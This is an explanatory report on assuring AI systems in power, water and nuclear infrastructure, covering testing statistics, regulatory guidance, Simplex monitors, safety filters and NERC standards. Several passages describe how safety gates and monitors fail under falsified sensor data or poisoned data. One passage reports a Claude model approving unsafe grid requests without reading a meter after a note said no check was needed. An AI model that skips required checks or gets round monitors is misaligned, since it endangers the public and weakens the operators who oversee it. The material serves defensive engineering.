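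Numbers like these led two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, to conclude in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical testing cannot establish the reliability of life-critical software. Ashmore (2014) was more hopeful, arguing in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. The two conclusions are compatible because a patient tester can verify a target failure rate of 1 in 100, but not one of 1 in 100 million hours. Ashmore also warned that standards are unlikely to require a calculation that only sometimes works, so a company that just follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce risk.

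### Why the count can mislead

The formula applies only if the trials resemble the real task. Suppose the utility has had 12 emergencies in 20 years. If the system got all 12 right in replay, that would rule out only failure rates of 22 percent or more. The utility could also replay 2,995 ordinary days, but the right recommendation on nearly all of them is to cut nothing, so a broken system that never recommended a cut would get almost all of them right.

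Trials may also depend on one another. Suppose the utility tests the system on 2,995 days of high demand, which come in ten-day heat waves. Within each heat wave, the weather is much the same and the same power plants are out of service, so if the system handles the first day, it will probably handle the other nine. The utility then has about 300 independent trials, which exclude a failure rate of 1 in 100, ten times the rate it thought it had excluded.

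Drift is a different problem, because the count only measures performance under the conditions of the trials. The 2,995 daily trials take about eight years, and a grid changes a lot in that time. The early trials may have been run on a grid without the data centers, batteries and solar farms that shape demand by the end. A utility can partly protect itself by stating in advance the range of conditions its evidence covers, known as the operational design domain. Al-Refai and colleagues point to ISO 21448, a safety standard that emphasizes defining this range, detecting when the system has left it, and then switching to a safe fallback.

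Model updates reset the count more abruptly. If a vendor replaces the model every month, each version gets no more than about 30 daily trials, enough to exclude a failure rate of 1 in 10. If an update changes very little, it may be fair to carry over part of the old evidence. But such updates are hard to identify from outside, because a small change to a model's training can alter its answers in situations nobody thought to test.

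### Simulation, earlier experience and proof

A utility that can't wait eight years can simulate thousands of emergencies overnight. It can also choose the most severe ones, such as a heat wave during which two power plants fail, and find weaknesses that might not appear in decades of operation.

Gaps in the simulator limit what simulations can show. Suppose 1 real emergency in 200 involves something the simulator leaves out, such as wildfire smoke disabling a power line. The AI system might fail in every one of those emergencies, so the utility could not rule out a failure rate of 1 in 200 no matter how many simulations it ran. To close the gaps, the utility has to compare the simulator with measurements from real events, especially events that surprised people.

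Experience at other utilities can also count as evidence. Suppose the same version has already handled 2,000 emergencies elsewhere without failing. If those grids were just like this one, the utility would need only 995 more successes to reach 2,995. If its engineers think the grids are similar enough for half of that experience to count, it would need 1,995. How much to discount the experience is a judgment, and the vendor will prefer a small discount. A long record is also weak evidence if nobody would have noticed the failures. For example, the vendor's statistics may leave out bad recommendations that operators ignored.

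In a formal proof, engineers describe the software and the required property in mathematics, then show that the property holds for every possible input. This suits simple, exact rules. For example, engineers can prove that a filter removes every circuit on a protected list, and trials would then add no evidence on that point. But the proof doesn't help if a hospital has moved to another circuit and nobody has updated the list. There is also no obvious way to prove that a recommendation is wise, because engineers would first need to define "wise" exactly.

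Proof can also strengthen a calculation that is otherwise unreliable. If two programs each fail once in 100 emergencies, both will fail together only once in 10,000, provided their failures are independent. Butler and Finelli challenged the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Both programs may fail on the same hard cases.

Suppose instead that a small checker reviews the AI system's recommendations, and that after a careful proof, engineers put the chance that the checker has any relevant flaw at 1 in 100. Even if a flawed checker would miss every mistake, a bad recommendation gets through only when the AI system errs and the checker is flawed, which again gives a chance of 1 in 10,000. This multiplication is sounder because a flawless checker handles hard cases as well as easy ones. It still assumes that the AI system's mistakes are independent of whether the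 checker is flawed, which would be false if the same wrong list had gone into both.

### Keeping an approval when the model changes

Manufacturers want to improve their AI medical devices after approval, but a full review of every change would be slow. So the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. The agency issued its final guidance on these plans, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025.

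*FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* (Vecchione) describes the three parts of such a plan. The manufacturer lists the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop, validate and introduce them, and assesses their effects. Once the FDA has accepted the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application for each one. Some other changes still need a new application, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025).

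For a hypothetical program that marks possible strokes on brain scans, the plan might let the manufacturer retrain the program every three months on images from new scanners, provided that each new version finds at least 94 percent of the strokes in 2,000 scans that the developers have never seen. If a version finds fewer, hospitals would keep using the old one. The plan would not let the manufacturer start selling the program for use on children, or let the program diagnose patients without a doctor.

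The approval remains valid because the FDA has reviewed the method for judging new versions, so it doesn't have to review each one. The FDA then relies heavily on the test to catch poor versions. If a poor version has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck and the manufacturer tries 20 poor versions, the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent. A good plan therefore limits the number of attempts or requires fresh scans.

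The FDA says its guidance documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities", as quoted by the law firm Knobbe. But a manufacturer needs the FDA's permission to sell most devices of this kind, so it has a strong reason to write a plan the agency will accept.

The same idea could work for load shedding. A plan might cover yearly retraining on new demand data and exclude any change that lets the AI system operate switches itself. Testing a change would be harder than in medicine, because hospitals produce plenty of scans with known answers, while a utility may have records of only a dozen real emergencies. Its plan would therefore depend much more on simulation. It would also be harder for the utility to find out that the model has changed. The consultancy Ampyx Cyber warns in *AI Change Management for Utilities* that a vendor's update can alter how an AI tool behaves without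 changing the configuration record that a grid security standard covers, so the utility's change process may miss it. A contract that requires the vendor to announce updates and keep the old version available during testing would solve much of this second problem.

### NIST's framework and its unfinished infrastructure profile

A utility can organize this work with the AI Risk Management Framework, whose four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) DHS adopted for its guidelines. For load shedding, governing would include deciding who may switch the AI system off, including overnight. Mapping would mean recording that the system only gives advice and listing the hospitals and pumping stations on the circuits it can recommend cutting. Measuring would include the trials and drills. If they turn out badly, managing might mean postponing the launch or paying for the second set of readings.

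NIST published the first version of its voluntary framework in January 2023 and is now revising it, according to the agency's *AI Risk Management Framework* page. The framework sets no pass mark, and Saparning complains that an organization can comply with all of it and still not know whether its system is safe enough for a power grid.

Saparning proposes scoring each use of an AI system from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment with human goals, effects on third parties, human control and auditability, and approving it only if the lowest score reaches a threshold that the jurisdiction has set for that kind of use. An advantage of this rule is that high accuracy could not make up for a missing off switch. However, Saparning defines risk as expected harm and then requires a high score on it, so the rule would make sense only if the scale were reversed to give less harm a higher score. Choosing the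 thresholds would be harder, because a regulator would need evidence about rare failures, which is scarce.

NIST has begun to adapt its framework to infrastructure. On April 7, 2026, it released a two-page outline for a "profile", a version of the framework for a particular use. The outline, *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), describes planned guidance to help operators choose risk management practices and tell vendors what they require. It covers old equipment, scattered sites and limited budgets. It also lists needs that ordinary office software rarely has to meet, including predictable behavior, failing safely and "graceful degradation" (losing performance gradually instead of all at once). Its examples include plant monitoring that detects when conditions have moved outside the range engineers have verified, which would help with drift.

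The concept note contains aims and a request for comments, so an operator can't yet comply with it. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page that the agency updated on September 30, 2026, still linked to the note. No public draft of the profile appears to have followed by early December.

In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that critical infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than anyone is putting safeguards in place. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on security problems they still struggle with. They want remedies now because changing course will cost more once AI is built into daily operations. A utility signing a contract this winter can at least use the concept note as a list of questions for the vendor, starting with the conditions in which the product has been tested and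 how it behaves outside them.

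## Limiting what an AI system is allowed to do

A water utility may never collect enough evidence to show that an AI system picks the right chlorine dose 9,999 times out of 10,000. It may still be able to show, from the chemistry and the pump's limits, that no dose the system can set would hurt anyone. The utility then needs much less evidence about the AI, because a mistake can do less harm.

### Bounded authority, reversibility and fallback

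Bounded authority means that an AI system can send only certain commands, of limited size, to certain equipment. Engineers might let the AI set the chlorine dose between 1 and 2 milligrams per liter and program the pump's own controller to ignore any command outside that range. The limit has to be enforced outside the AI system, because telling a model about a limit does not enforce it. In Anthropic's 2026 incidents, the models were told that they had no internet access but were still connected.

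An action is reversible if people or software can undo it before it does serious harm. *Grid-Agent* (2025) describes a research system that uses language models to propose fixes for power grid problems. The system tests the fixes in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and can roll changes back automatically. Actions on a real grid are harder to undo. A utility can reconnect a neighborhood within minutes, but that doesn't help a patient whose ventilator stopped in the meantime.

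A fallback is whatever runs the service when the AI system stops or staff switch it off, such as an older control program or a crew working by hand. A waterworks can often stop a pump for an hour because its tank holds enough water. A power grid can't pause because supply has to match demand every second, so its fallback must be able to run the grid.

The system also needs a way to determine when to use the fallback. In runtime assurance, a separate, simpler mechanism monitors the complex controller during operation and overrides it before it crosses a safety limit. Al-Refai and colleagues identify limited use of runtime monitoring as one of the gaps in all four fields they surveyed, including power systems and communication networks.

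### The Simplex architecture

Simplex, a classic design for runtime assurance, combines a complex controller that nobody can fully verify, a simple verified controller, and a monitor that switches between them. Engineers originally proposed it for testing new controllers safely on dangerous equipment, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025).

Suppose an AI controller fills a 10-meter water tank when electricity is cheap. A monitor reads the water level once a minute. A simple controller can only close the inlet valve. A switching rule sets the level at which the monitor takes control away from the AI.

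The monitor must switch to the simple controller before the water reaches 10 meters, where the tank overflows, because the valve takes 10 minutes to close. At full flow the water rises 3 centimeters a minute, so if the flow falls steadily while the valve closes, the water rises another 15 centimeters. It can also rise 3 centimeters between two readings, so the monitor must switch at 9.82 meters or lower. If the water is already at 9.9 meters with the valve fully open, the simple controller can no longer prevent an overflow.

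*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything, but it isn't safe. If a car at distance d from a wall can brake at a rate a, its speed v is safe only when v² ≤ 2ad. With hard braking of 8 meters per second squared, a car at 100 miles per hour needs about 125 meters to stop. A monitor has to enforce this condition, which is stricter than the obvious rule against touching the wall, because switching to a backup controller is useless once the car has hit the wall.

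Simplex largely solves the problem of frequent model updates. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers don't have to repeat the safety verification when the complex controller changes, and that a more complex controller doesn't make the verification harder. A vendor could replace the AI model every month without changing the valve, the monitor or the proof about them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority. Even a very capable AI keeps its authority only while the monitor's conditions hold.

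The utility still needs some confidence in the AI, as Hobbs and colleagues stress. Suppose the simple controller fails once in 10,000 activations. If the AI triggers it once a year, an overflow is very unlikely. If a bad update makes the AI push the level up ten times a day, the simple controller has to step in 3,650 times a year, and the utility can expect an overflow about every three years.

Simplex also requires a simple controller that can keep the system safe, and engineers have to know which conditions it can recover from. If they underestimate that range, the monitor will switch to the simple controller too early and waste much of what the AI can do. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) addresses this problem for a mobile robot by having it choose among several simple controllers as conditions change. The robot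 stayed safe in simulations and on real hardware when the researchers deliberately introduced faults. But a robot can usually stop safely, so a verified backup is much easier to design for it than for a power grid.

### Safety filters

A safety filter leaves the AI in control and changes only its unsafe commands, by as little as possible. Many filters use a control barrier function, written h, which measures how much safety margin is left. It is positive when the system is safe and negative when it has broken a limit. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) explains the version for systems that act in steps, in which each step may use up only a bounded part of the margin. A simple form of the rule is

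h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(now),

where γ is the largest share of the margin that one step may use.

For the water tank, h is 10 meters minus the level. If the level is 8 meters and γ is 20 percent, the margin is 2 meters and must still be at least 1.6 meters after one step, so the level may rise by at most 0.4 meters. The filter passes on an AI command that would raise the level by 0.3 meters, but cuts a rise of 0.7 meters to 0.4.

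| Step | Level at the start | Margin | Largest rise allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.00 m | 2.00 m | 0.40 m |
| 2 | 8.40 m | 1.60 m | 0.32 m |
| 3 | 8.72 m | 1.28 m | 0.26 m |
| 11 | 9.79 m | 0.21 m | 0.04 m |

Even if the AI always requests the maximum allowed, the margin after n steps is 2 × 0.8ⁿ meters, which never reaches zero. The AI has plenty of freedom when the tank is half empty and almost none when it is nearly full. When many settings must be adjusted at once, as on a power grid, the filter has to solve a small optimization problem at every step to find the safe command closest to the one the AI requested.

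The guarantee holds only if a safe command is always available. If a storm sends water into the tank faster than the valve can hold it back, no command satisfies the rule. Filters can also worsen the performance of a controller that worked well without them. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) describes how a filtered system may settle in an undesired state. For instance, a delivery robot with a pillar between it and its goal might stop safely in front of the pillar and never complete the delivery.

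A wrong sensor reading is more dangerous. Suppose the true level is 9.8 meters but the sensor has stuck at 8. The filter calculates a margin of 2 meters and allows a rise of 0.4 meters, so the water reaches 10.2 meters and spills over. With the correct reading, the filter would have allowed only 0.04 meters. An auditor who checked the filter's mathematics and code would find no mistake. The AI reads the same sensor, so it also treats the rise as safe, and its agreement with the filter is not evidence that the level is safe. A cheap float switch that cuts the pump at 9.5 meters would have prevented the spill, because it doesn't use the sensor.

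### Tests on simulated grids and a simulated plant

Researchers tested several of these safeguards in 2026, all in simulation. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) places a gate between an AI agent and a small standard test grid with 14 connection points. The gate calculates how each proposed command would affect the grid and blocks the command if it would overload a line or disconnect an area. Instead of a real language model, Rafy used a random generator set to propose unsafe commands 84 percent of the time. It proposed 421 unsafe commands in 500 trials, and the gate blocked all of them. A filter that looked for suspicious text in the prompts let 210 through.

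Rafy used the same grid model to run the gate and to decide which commands counted as unsafe, which makes the perfect score less impressive. In a more useful test, Rafy deliberately made the model wrong. When real power lines could carry 20 percent less than the model assumed, the gate accepted 30 percent of the unsafe commands.

In *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, Xia (2026) tested the same problem as the stuck tank sensor on a simulated local grid with 26 solar installations. Solar owners asked to export more power, which can push the voltage above its limit. An attacker falsified the installations' data, which both the requesting agent and the gate relied on. Xia compared several gates on 1,654 requests, all deliberately close to the limit.

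| What the gate relies on | Unsafe requests approved under attack | Safe requests rejected without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| A grid model and a test for bad data | 95% | 3% |
| The same, after asking the solar installations for fresh readings | 94% | 3% |
| The same model and test, with an extra 1% voltage margin | 22% | 100% |
| The same model and test, with readings from independent meters and a small trial step | 3.1% | 22% |

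Querying the solar installations again didn't help, because the attacker repeated the false data. A wider margin rejected every safe request and still let many unsafe ones through. Four readings from customers' electricity meters, which the attacker couldn't alter, worked far better. The gate that used these readings still rejected 22 percent of safe requests, which is a real drawback, although it would probably reject a smaller share on a grid with fewer borderline requests.

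Even the best gate was vulnerable because it took the current voltage from the independent meters but predicted the voltage rise partly from the falsified solar data. When Xia let attackers exploit this, the gate approved 87 percent of unsafe requests. After Xia based the prediction on limits the grid operator had set itself, the most effective attack got 20 percent of them approved. An engineer who adds an independent sensor should therefore also check every other input to the safety calculation.

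Xia also tested three Claude models as the agent. Without any gate, they usually checked the independent meters on their own, and none of the 174 unsafe requests under the basic attack ended in a violation. But when the models were given a note that no check was necessary, the smallest one approved two unsafe requests without reading a meter. Across the tests with false data and wrong equipment records, adding the gate removed seven violations and caused none. The numbers are small, but they support enforcing a check outside the agent, so that the agent can't skip it because of a note.

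Safeguards can also waste energy. In *GridAnchor*, Bahi and Masrur (2026) simulated a rural grid run by three AI agents and inserted false outputs, such as a number in the wrong units. Over 16 test days, the unprotected system carried out an average of 37.7 bad actions per run. A safety filter that adjusted every action prevented them all but wasted 50.0 megawatt-hours of renewable energy, compared with 30.1 in the unprotected system. A checker that stepped in only when it detected a problem also prevented them all and wasted 32.7. Several simpler detectors came close to that result when paired with the same repair method.

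Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, tested a language model on a simulated distillation column, a tower that separates liquids. The model proposed purity targets every five minutes, and ordinary controllers operated the valves. A safety gate simulated the next 30 minutes, checked nine limits, and kept the last accepted targets if any check failed. In 534 of the gate's 590 interventions, the product's required purity was exactly at a safety limit, so even a sensible proposal could trigger the gate. A plant with limits like these would overwhelm its staff with alarms, however good the AI was.

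Rosenthal's results also suggest that a plant could let the model move the column to new targets but not hold it steady after a disturbance. The model beat a standard controller at the first task under unusual conditions, but its error was about ten times larger at the second.

### Does a human in the loop make a system safe?

Companies often respond to worries about AI by putting a human in the loop. The AI proposes actions, and a person must review and approve each one before the system carries it out. This prevents unsafe actions only if the person has the time, information, skill and authority to refuse them.

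There may be only seconds to act. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona, and his F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, called for a recovery three times. A runtime assurance system installed less than two years earlier saved him by taking over the controls, leveling the wings and pulling the plane up less than 3,000 feet above the ground, as Hobbs and colleagues recount. Decisions in a water plant are usually slower, but an operator who has to approve 60 actions an hour has only one minute for each.

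Staff also need independent information, because they can't catch a bad reading if they see only what the AI sees, as in the load-shedding example. Even good independent evidence may not be enough, because a wrong suggestion can sway people who have that evidence in front of them. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested 27 radiologists, who rated mammograms shown with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced readers chose the right rating about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82 percent to about 45 percent.

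Skill can fade when software does the work. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that had started using AI to spot growths. In examinations without AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28 percent of patients before the centers introduced it and 22 percent afterward. The study was observational, so something else may have contributed to the drop. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. Their hand-flying held up fairly well, but many had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. If the same is true in a control room, a drill in which staff only turn valves by hand doesn't practice keeping track of the system, the skill they are most likely to lose.

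An operator's authority to reject an AI system's advice depends mostly on how the company treats operators who do so. If a controller rejects the advice and the power goes out, she will have to explain her decision, perhaps to her manager and a regulator, whereas if she had accepted bad advice, she could blame the software. She therefore has a strong incentive to accept the advice, even though she has the formal right to refuse it.

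Human approval is a good safeguard for a decision that takes hours, such as whether to replace a generator part, if the person can inspect the part, but it is a poor safeguard when a tired operator has to catch a rare mistake in seconds.

### The December 2025 joint guidance

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, the joint guidance that sorts AI uses by Purdue level, gives the most detailed official advice on these limits. CISA wrote it with the FBI, the National Security Agency's AI Security Center, and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. The nine agencies issued it on December 3, 2025.

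The agencies set out four principles. Operators should understand AI, including its risks and the training their staff need. They should consider whether a particular use in OT is worthwhile and whether an established technology would be enough. They should set up governance and assurance, with clear roles, audits and tests that start on equipment outside the live plant. They should also build in oversight and fail-safe practices.

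The agencies warn against letting language models make safety decisions because the models are unreliable, but don't define a safety decision. If a technician asks a chatbot whether a pressure relief valve's inspection can wait until spring and it says yes, its answer may determine the decision even though the technician makes it.

The agencies prefer designs in which the plant pushes readings out to the AI system and the AI has no lasting connection back in. They recommend one-way transfers where data must reach the business network. An attacker who takes over the AI then can't use it to reach the pumps. This is a strict kind of bounded authority, because an AI system with no way in can't control anything directly, though it can still give bad advice to a person who can.

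The agencies hold people ultimately responsible for safety. They ask operators to involve staff in critical decisions and to train them to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses. They also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails.

For fail-safe operation, operators should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control, and should set thresholds for doing so. Their emergency plans should cover the new ways an AI system can fail. The agencies also suggest contracts that let operators switch AI features off, and advise operators to ask whether a product can run without constant access to the vendor's cloud.

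The guidance leaves out many of the numbers an engineer would want. The agencies tell operators to "limit" active control by AI, but they don't specify how much, how long a person needs to review an action, or how independent a second sensor has to be. In their example, the model that predicts generator failures has business targets of 25 percent less downtime and 15 percent lower maintenance costs. However, false alarms are only required to be "rare", and there is no figure for failures the model may miss. The agencies also acknowledge that AI systems may not meet the safety certifications that infrastructure requires, but they don't offer another route to approval.

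All of the nine agencies' advice is voluntary. A utility that ignores it and lets an AI system run its pumps with no fallback breaks the law only if some other rule forbids doing so.

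## Energy and water: reliability and security standards

The high-voltage power grid has reliability standards, which are binding rules about how the power system must perform, whatever technology a company uses. Under one of these standards, a utility that lets an AI system run a major transmission path beyond its limit for too long can face a fine of more than $1 million a day.

### How NERC makes and enforces a standard

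In August 2003, an alarm system in an Ohio control room failed without the operators noticing. Power lines sagged into trees and switched off one after another, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost electricity. Reliability rules were voluntary at the time. Congress made them mandatory in 2005 and put the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) in charge. FERC then chose a nonprofit, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), to write and enforce the rules.

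FERC can approve a standard, send it back, or order NERC to deal with a problem, but it can't write the standard itself. NERC appoints a drafting team, mostly people from utilities. The industry votes on the draft, and NERC's board adopts it before it goes to FERC. NERC and six regional organizations then audit companies and propose penalties. Companies therefore have a large part in writing the standards they must obey, which keeps the standards workable but also gives companies a chance to weaken them.

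The standards process can move quickly. In July 2026, FERC ordered NERC to write standards for data centers and other large computing sites (Patel, 2026, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*). The draft had passed its final industry vote by mid-October. It covers sites that draw at least 50 megawatts and connect at 100 kilovolts or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC sent its proposal to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). These rules address AI as an electricity customer whose sudden changes in demand can upset the grid. They don't cover AI systems that grid operators use in their control rooms.

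Other standards take much longer. In 2016, NERC began a project that later covered virtualization, software that lets one physical machine act as several computers. In July 2024, it asked FERC to approve the 11 resulting standards, and FERC did so in March 2026 (FERC, 2026). They take effect in 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026).

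NERC has no authority over local distribution, the lines that run down a street, which states regulate. New York has audited its utilities' use of AI and found risk in a "growing dependency" on it, according to a headline in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

### When the cyber standards cover a model

NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards mainly cover the security of the grid's computers. A company sorts its systems into high, medium and low impact by how much their loss or misuse could harm the grid. For high- and medium-impact systems, it must check the backgrounds of people with access, guard the network boundary, record software configurations and plan for recovery. Low-impact systems have lighter rules, which FERC strengthened when it approved CIP-003-11, a new version of one standard.

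According to NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026), most operational technology (OT) on the grid now falls outside the stricter rules because it is either low-impact or too small to qualify. But many small solar and battery sites can together matter as much as one big power plant, so an attacker who reached enough of them at once could do large-scale damage.

The standards apply to devices, including their software and data, so they cover a model through the computer it runs on. That computer is a "BES Cyber Asset" (BES stands for bulk electric system) if its failure or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes, even if the company has a backup. A computer that doesn't meet this test may still be a "Protected Cyber Asset" if it shares a guarded network with a more important system, according to the definition FERC repeated in the Federal Register (2025).

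| AI system | Probable status under CIP |
|---|---|
| A model on a control-room server that recommends emergency switching | BES Cyber Asset, if a bad or missing answer could harm the grid within 15 minutes |
| A maintenance model on another server inside the same guarded network | Protected Cyber Asset |
| A model on the office network that forecasts tomorrow's demand | Neither, though rules on sensitive grid information may cover its data |
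| A chatbot on an employee's phone | Neither, though giving it sensitive grid information could break those same rules |

A maintenance model can gain or lose CIP protection when staff move it to another server, even though its advice is no better or worse. A bad demand forecast can leave a region short of power the next evening, but the 15-minute test usually excludes the forecasting computer. Because CIP deals with security, a company could follow every CIP rule and still run a badly trained model.

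### Models in the cloud

Many AI vendors run their models in the cloud, where the CIP standards fit badly. *Project 2023-09 Risk Management for Third-Party Cloud Services* (Folkerth, 2026) explains that utilities must identify particular devices under the standards and guard the network around them. A cloud customer rents a service that may move between machines, so the utility has no fixed device to identify.

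Folkerth is on the team drafting new rules. In August 2025 the team gave up on revising the existing standards and started a parallel set, the "100-series". These standards would set out what a utility must achieve, and the utility would write a security plan explaining how. The utility would have to use the new set for any system with a cloud component but could keep the old one for everything else.

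As of August 2026, NERC had published draft language for four of the new standards, but compliance was not required (HSI, *NERC CIP 100 Series*, 2026). Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026) gives the end of 2027 as the target for finishing the project. Until then, a utility that wants AI close to its controls has a good reason to run the model on its own premises, as an experimental alarm tool from a national laboratory already does (Choi, *Control Room of the Future*, 2026).

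The new approach should suit AI better, but it will also make audits harder. Auditors will have to judge whether a plan is good enough rather than just check a list of devices, and some of the evidence may belong to the cloud provider. Morgan Lewis advises utilities to consider contracts that give them logs, audit rights and notice of changes.

### Who answers for a bad recommendation?

NERC's standards bind the companies on its register, such as transmission operators and power plant owners, but AI vendors usually aren't on it. If a vendor's system recommends switching off the wrong line and an operator follows the advice, NERC will ask the utility to explain. The utility can hold the vendor responsible only through its contract or the courts.

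It is less clear who can find out what went wrong, because the utility has the legal duty but the vendor may have the only records of which version was running and what data it used. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical transmission accident in which unclear responsibility between vendor and operator is one of the things that would slow the response.

An opinion post on Energy Central argues that an AI agent should never control a system that operates or monitors the grid, because nobody can fully audit a large language model or be sure that a fix will last. It also says NERC should never let agents count as vetted staff under CIP-004, the standard on background checks and training. The argument is strong against giving an agent an operator's login, but weaker against a design like Simplex, whose safety doesn't depend on auditing the model.

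### Screening 10,000 possible failures

Grid operators follow the N-1 rule, which requires a grid with N pieces of equipment to keep working after the loss of any one of them. Suppose two lines, each able to carry 1,000 megawatts, feed a city that draws 1,200. Each line carries 600, well within its limit, but if one fails, the other has to carry all 1,200 and overloads. The operator therefore has to act while both lines are still working, for instance by starting a power plant inside the city.

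A power grid has thousands of lines, transformers and generators. NERC requires transmission operators to assess the grid at least every 30 minutes, including what would happen after possible failures, but doesn't specify which software to use.

Suppose an operator has a list of 10,000 possible failures, and calculating the effects of each one takes a fifth of a second. The whole list takes 33 minutes, which is too slow, so the operator buys an AI model that screens the list in about a second and passes on only the failures that look dangerous. Fifty of the 10,000 failures are dangerous. The model catches 98 percent of those and wrongly flags 2 percent of the harmless ones.

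| | Flagged by the model | Cleared by the model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 49 | 1 | 50 |
| Harmless | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |
| Total | 248 | 9,752 | 10,000 |

The operator now runs the conventional calculation on the 248 flagged cases, which takes about 50 seconds and identifies the 199 false alarms. The calculation doesn't catch the missed failure, because nobody runs it on the cases the model has cleared.

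The model misses an average of one dangerous failure per run. If the misses are independent, it catches all 50 in about 36 percent of runs. A miss does damage only if that piece of equipment then breaks. If each piece breaks about once in ten years, the chance that the missed one breaks in the next half hour is about 1 in 175,000. But the operator runs the model 17,520 times a year, so it can expect a missed failure to happen about once a decade. The true rate could easily be higher, since a storm breaks equipment and also puts the grid into conditions that are rare in the model's training data.

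In each run, the operator could calculate 500 randomly chosen failures from those the model cleared. That would give only a 5 percent chance of finding any given miss in time to act on it. Over a day, though, these checks would find two or three misses, so staff would soon notice if the model were getting worse.

A better solution is to let the model set the order of the calculations without removing any. Ten processors can work through the whole list in 3 minutes and 20 seconds. If the failures that the model flags go first, the operator learns of 49 dangerous ones within about 5 seconds and of the one it missed a few minutes later. A mistake by the model then delays a warning by only a few minutes, and the operator can meet the standard without proving that the model is 98 percent accurate. The calculation still needs correct data about the grid, like the gate in Rafy's simulation.

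### What NERC and the Department of Energy have published on AI

NERC has mostly written about what AI could do for the grid. Its *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, sent to the Department of Energy after a 2023 executive order on AI, concentrate on the benefits for reliability. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, also focuses on benefits in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper on uses of machine learning in grid operations and planning. The paper suggests that machine learning can give control-room staff real-time recommendations that help them decide faster and with better information.

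The 2026 roadmap describes a hypothetical AI incident in which an attacker poisons the data behind an autonomous voltage system. The system then repeatedly raises and lowers the settings on several transformers until some customers lose power. Yet none of the roadmap's recommendations is specific to AI. They cover basics such as stronger logins and encrypted communications, along with faster work on the cloud standards.

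NERC's industry survey helps explain this. Respondents ranked attacks on AI tools 18th of 21 risks, well below ransomware and outdated equipment (Buchanan, 2026, *CIP Roadmap*). That was probably reasonable in July 2025, when few utilities had AI near their controls. But the survey received only 88 responses, and 43 of them showed fatigue with the number of risks, so the lower end of the ranking may not be reliable. The survey also took place a year before AI models broke into real companies during tests.

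The Department of Energy published its own risk assessment in April 2024. It sorts the risks into accidental failures of AI, attacks on AI, attackers' use of AI, and compromise of the AI software supply chain. The Homeland Security guidelines have no separate category for the supply chain. That risk matters a great deal to a utility that buys its models, because a model with a hidden flaw from its supplier could pass every test the utility thinks to run.

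The department's cybersecurity office, CESER, plans to expand an AI testbed under AI-FORTS, a program in its strategic plan for 2026 to 2030. A shared testbed could be especially useful to small utilities, which can't afford to build their own realistic copy of a grid.

### Nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses each reactor, so it can examine a proposed use of AI before a plant relies on it. Its 2023 strategic plan for AI classifies uses by level of autonomy, from AI that gives a person information to AI that acts with no human involved. In one modest early use, the Diablo Canyon plant in California adopted an AI tool to search its huge archive of documents.

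Under long-standing Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules, only licensed operators may work a reactor's controls, and a plant needs approval before making a change that would raise the risk of an accident more than minimally. An AI tool that searches documents is unlikely to conflict with either rule, but one that adjusted the reactor's power would raise hard questions under both. The details may change, because a May 2025 executive order directed the commission to overhaul its regulations.

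### Water

The United States has strict rules for drinking water quality but weak ones for the computers that control its treatment. Water utilities must keep chlorine at or below 4 milligrams per liter on average over a year. Those that treat river or lake water must not let the disinfectant entering their pipes stay below 0.2 milligrams per liter for more than four hours. These limits apply whether a person or an AI system sets the dose. They don't cover how to stop a bad dose from reaching customers, which requires safeguards such as the filters and float switches described earlier for a water tank.

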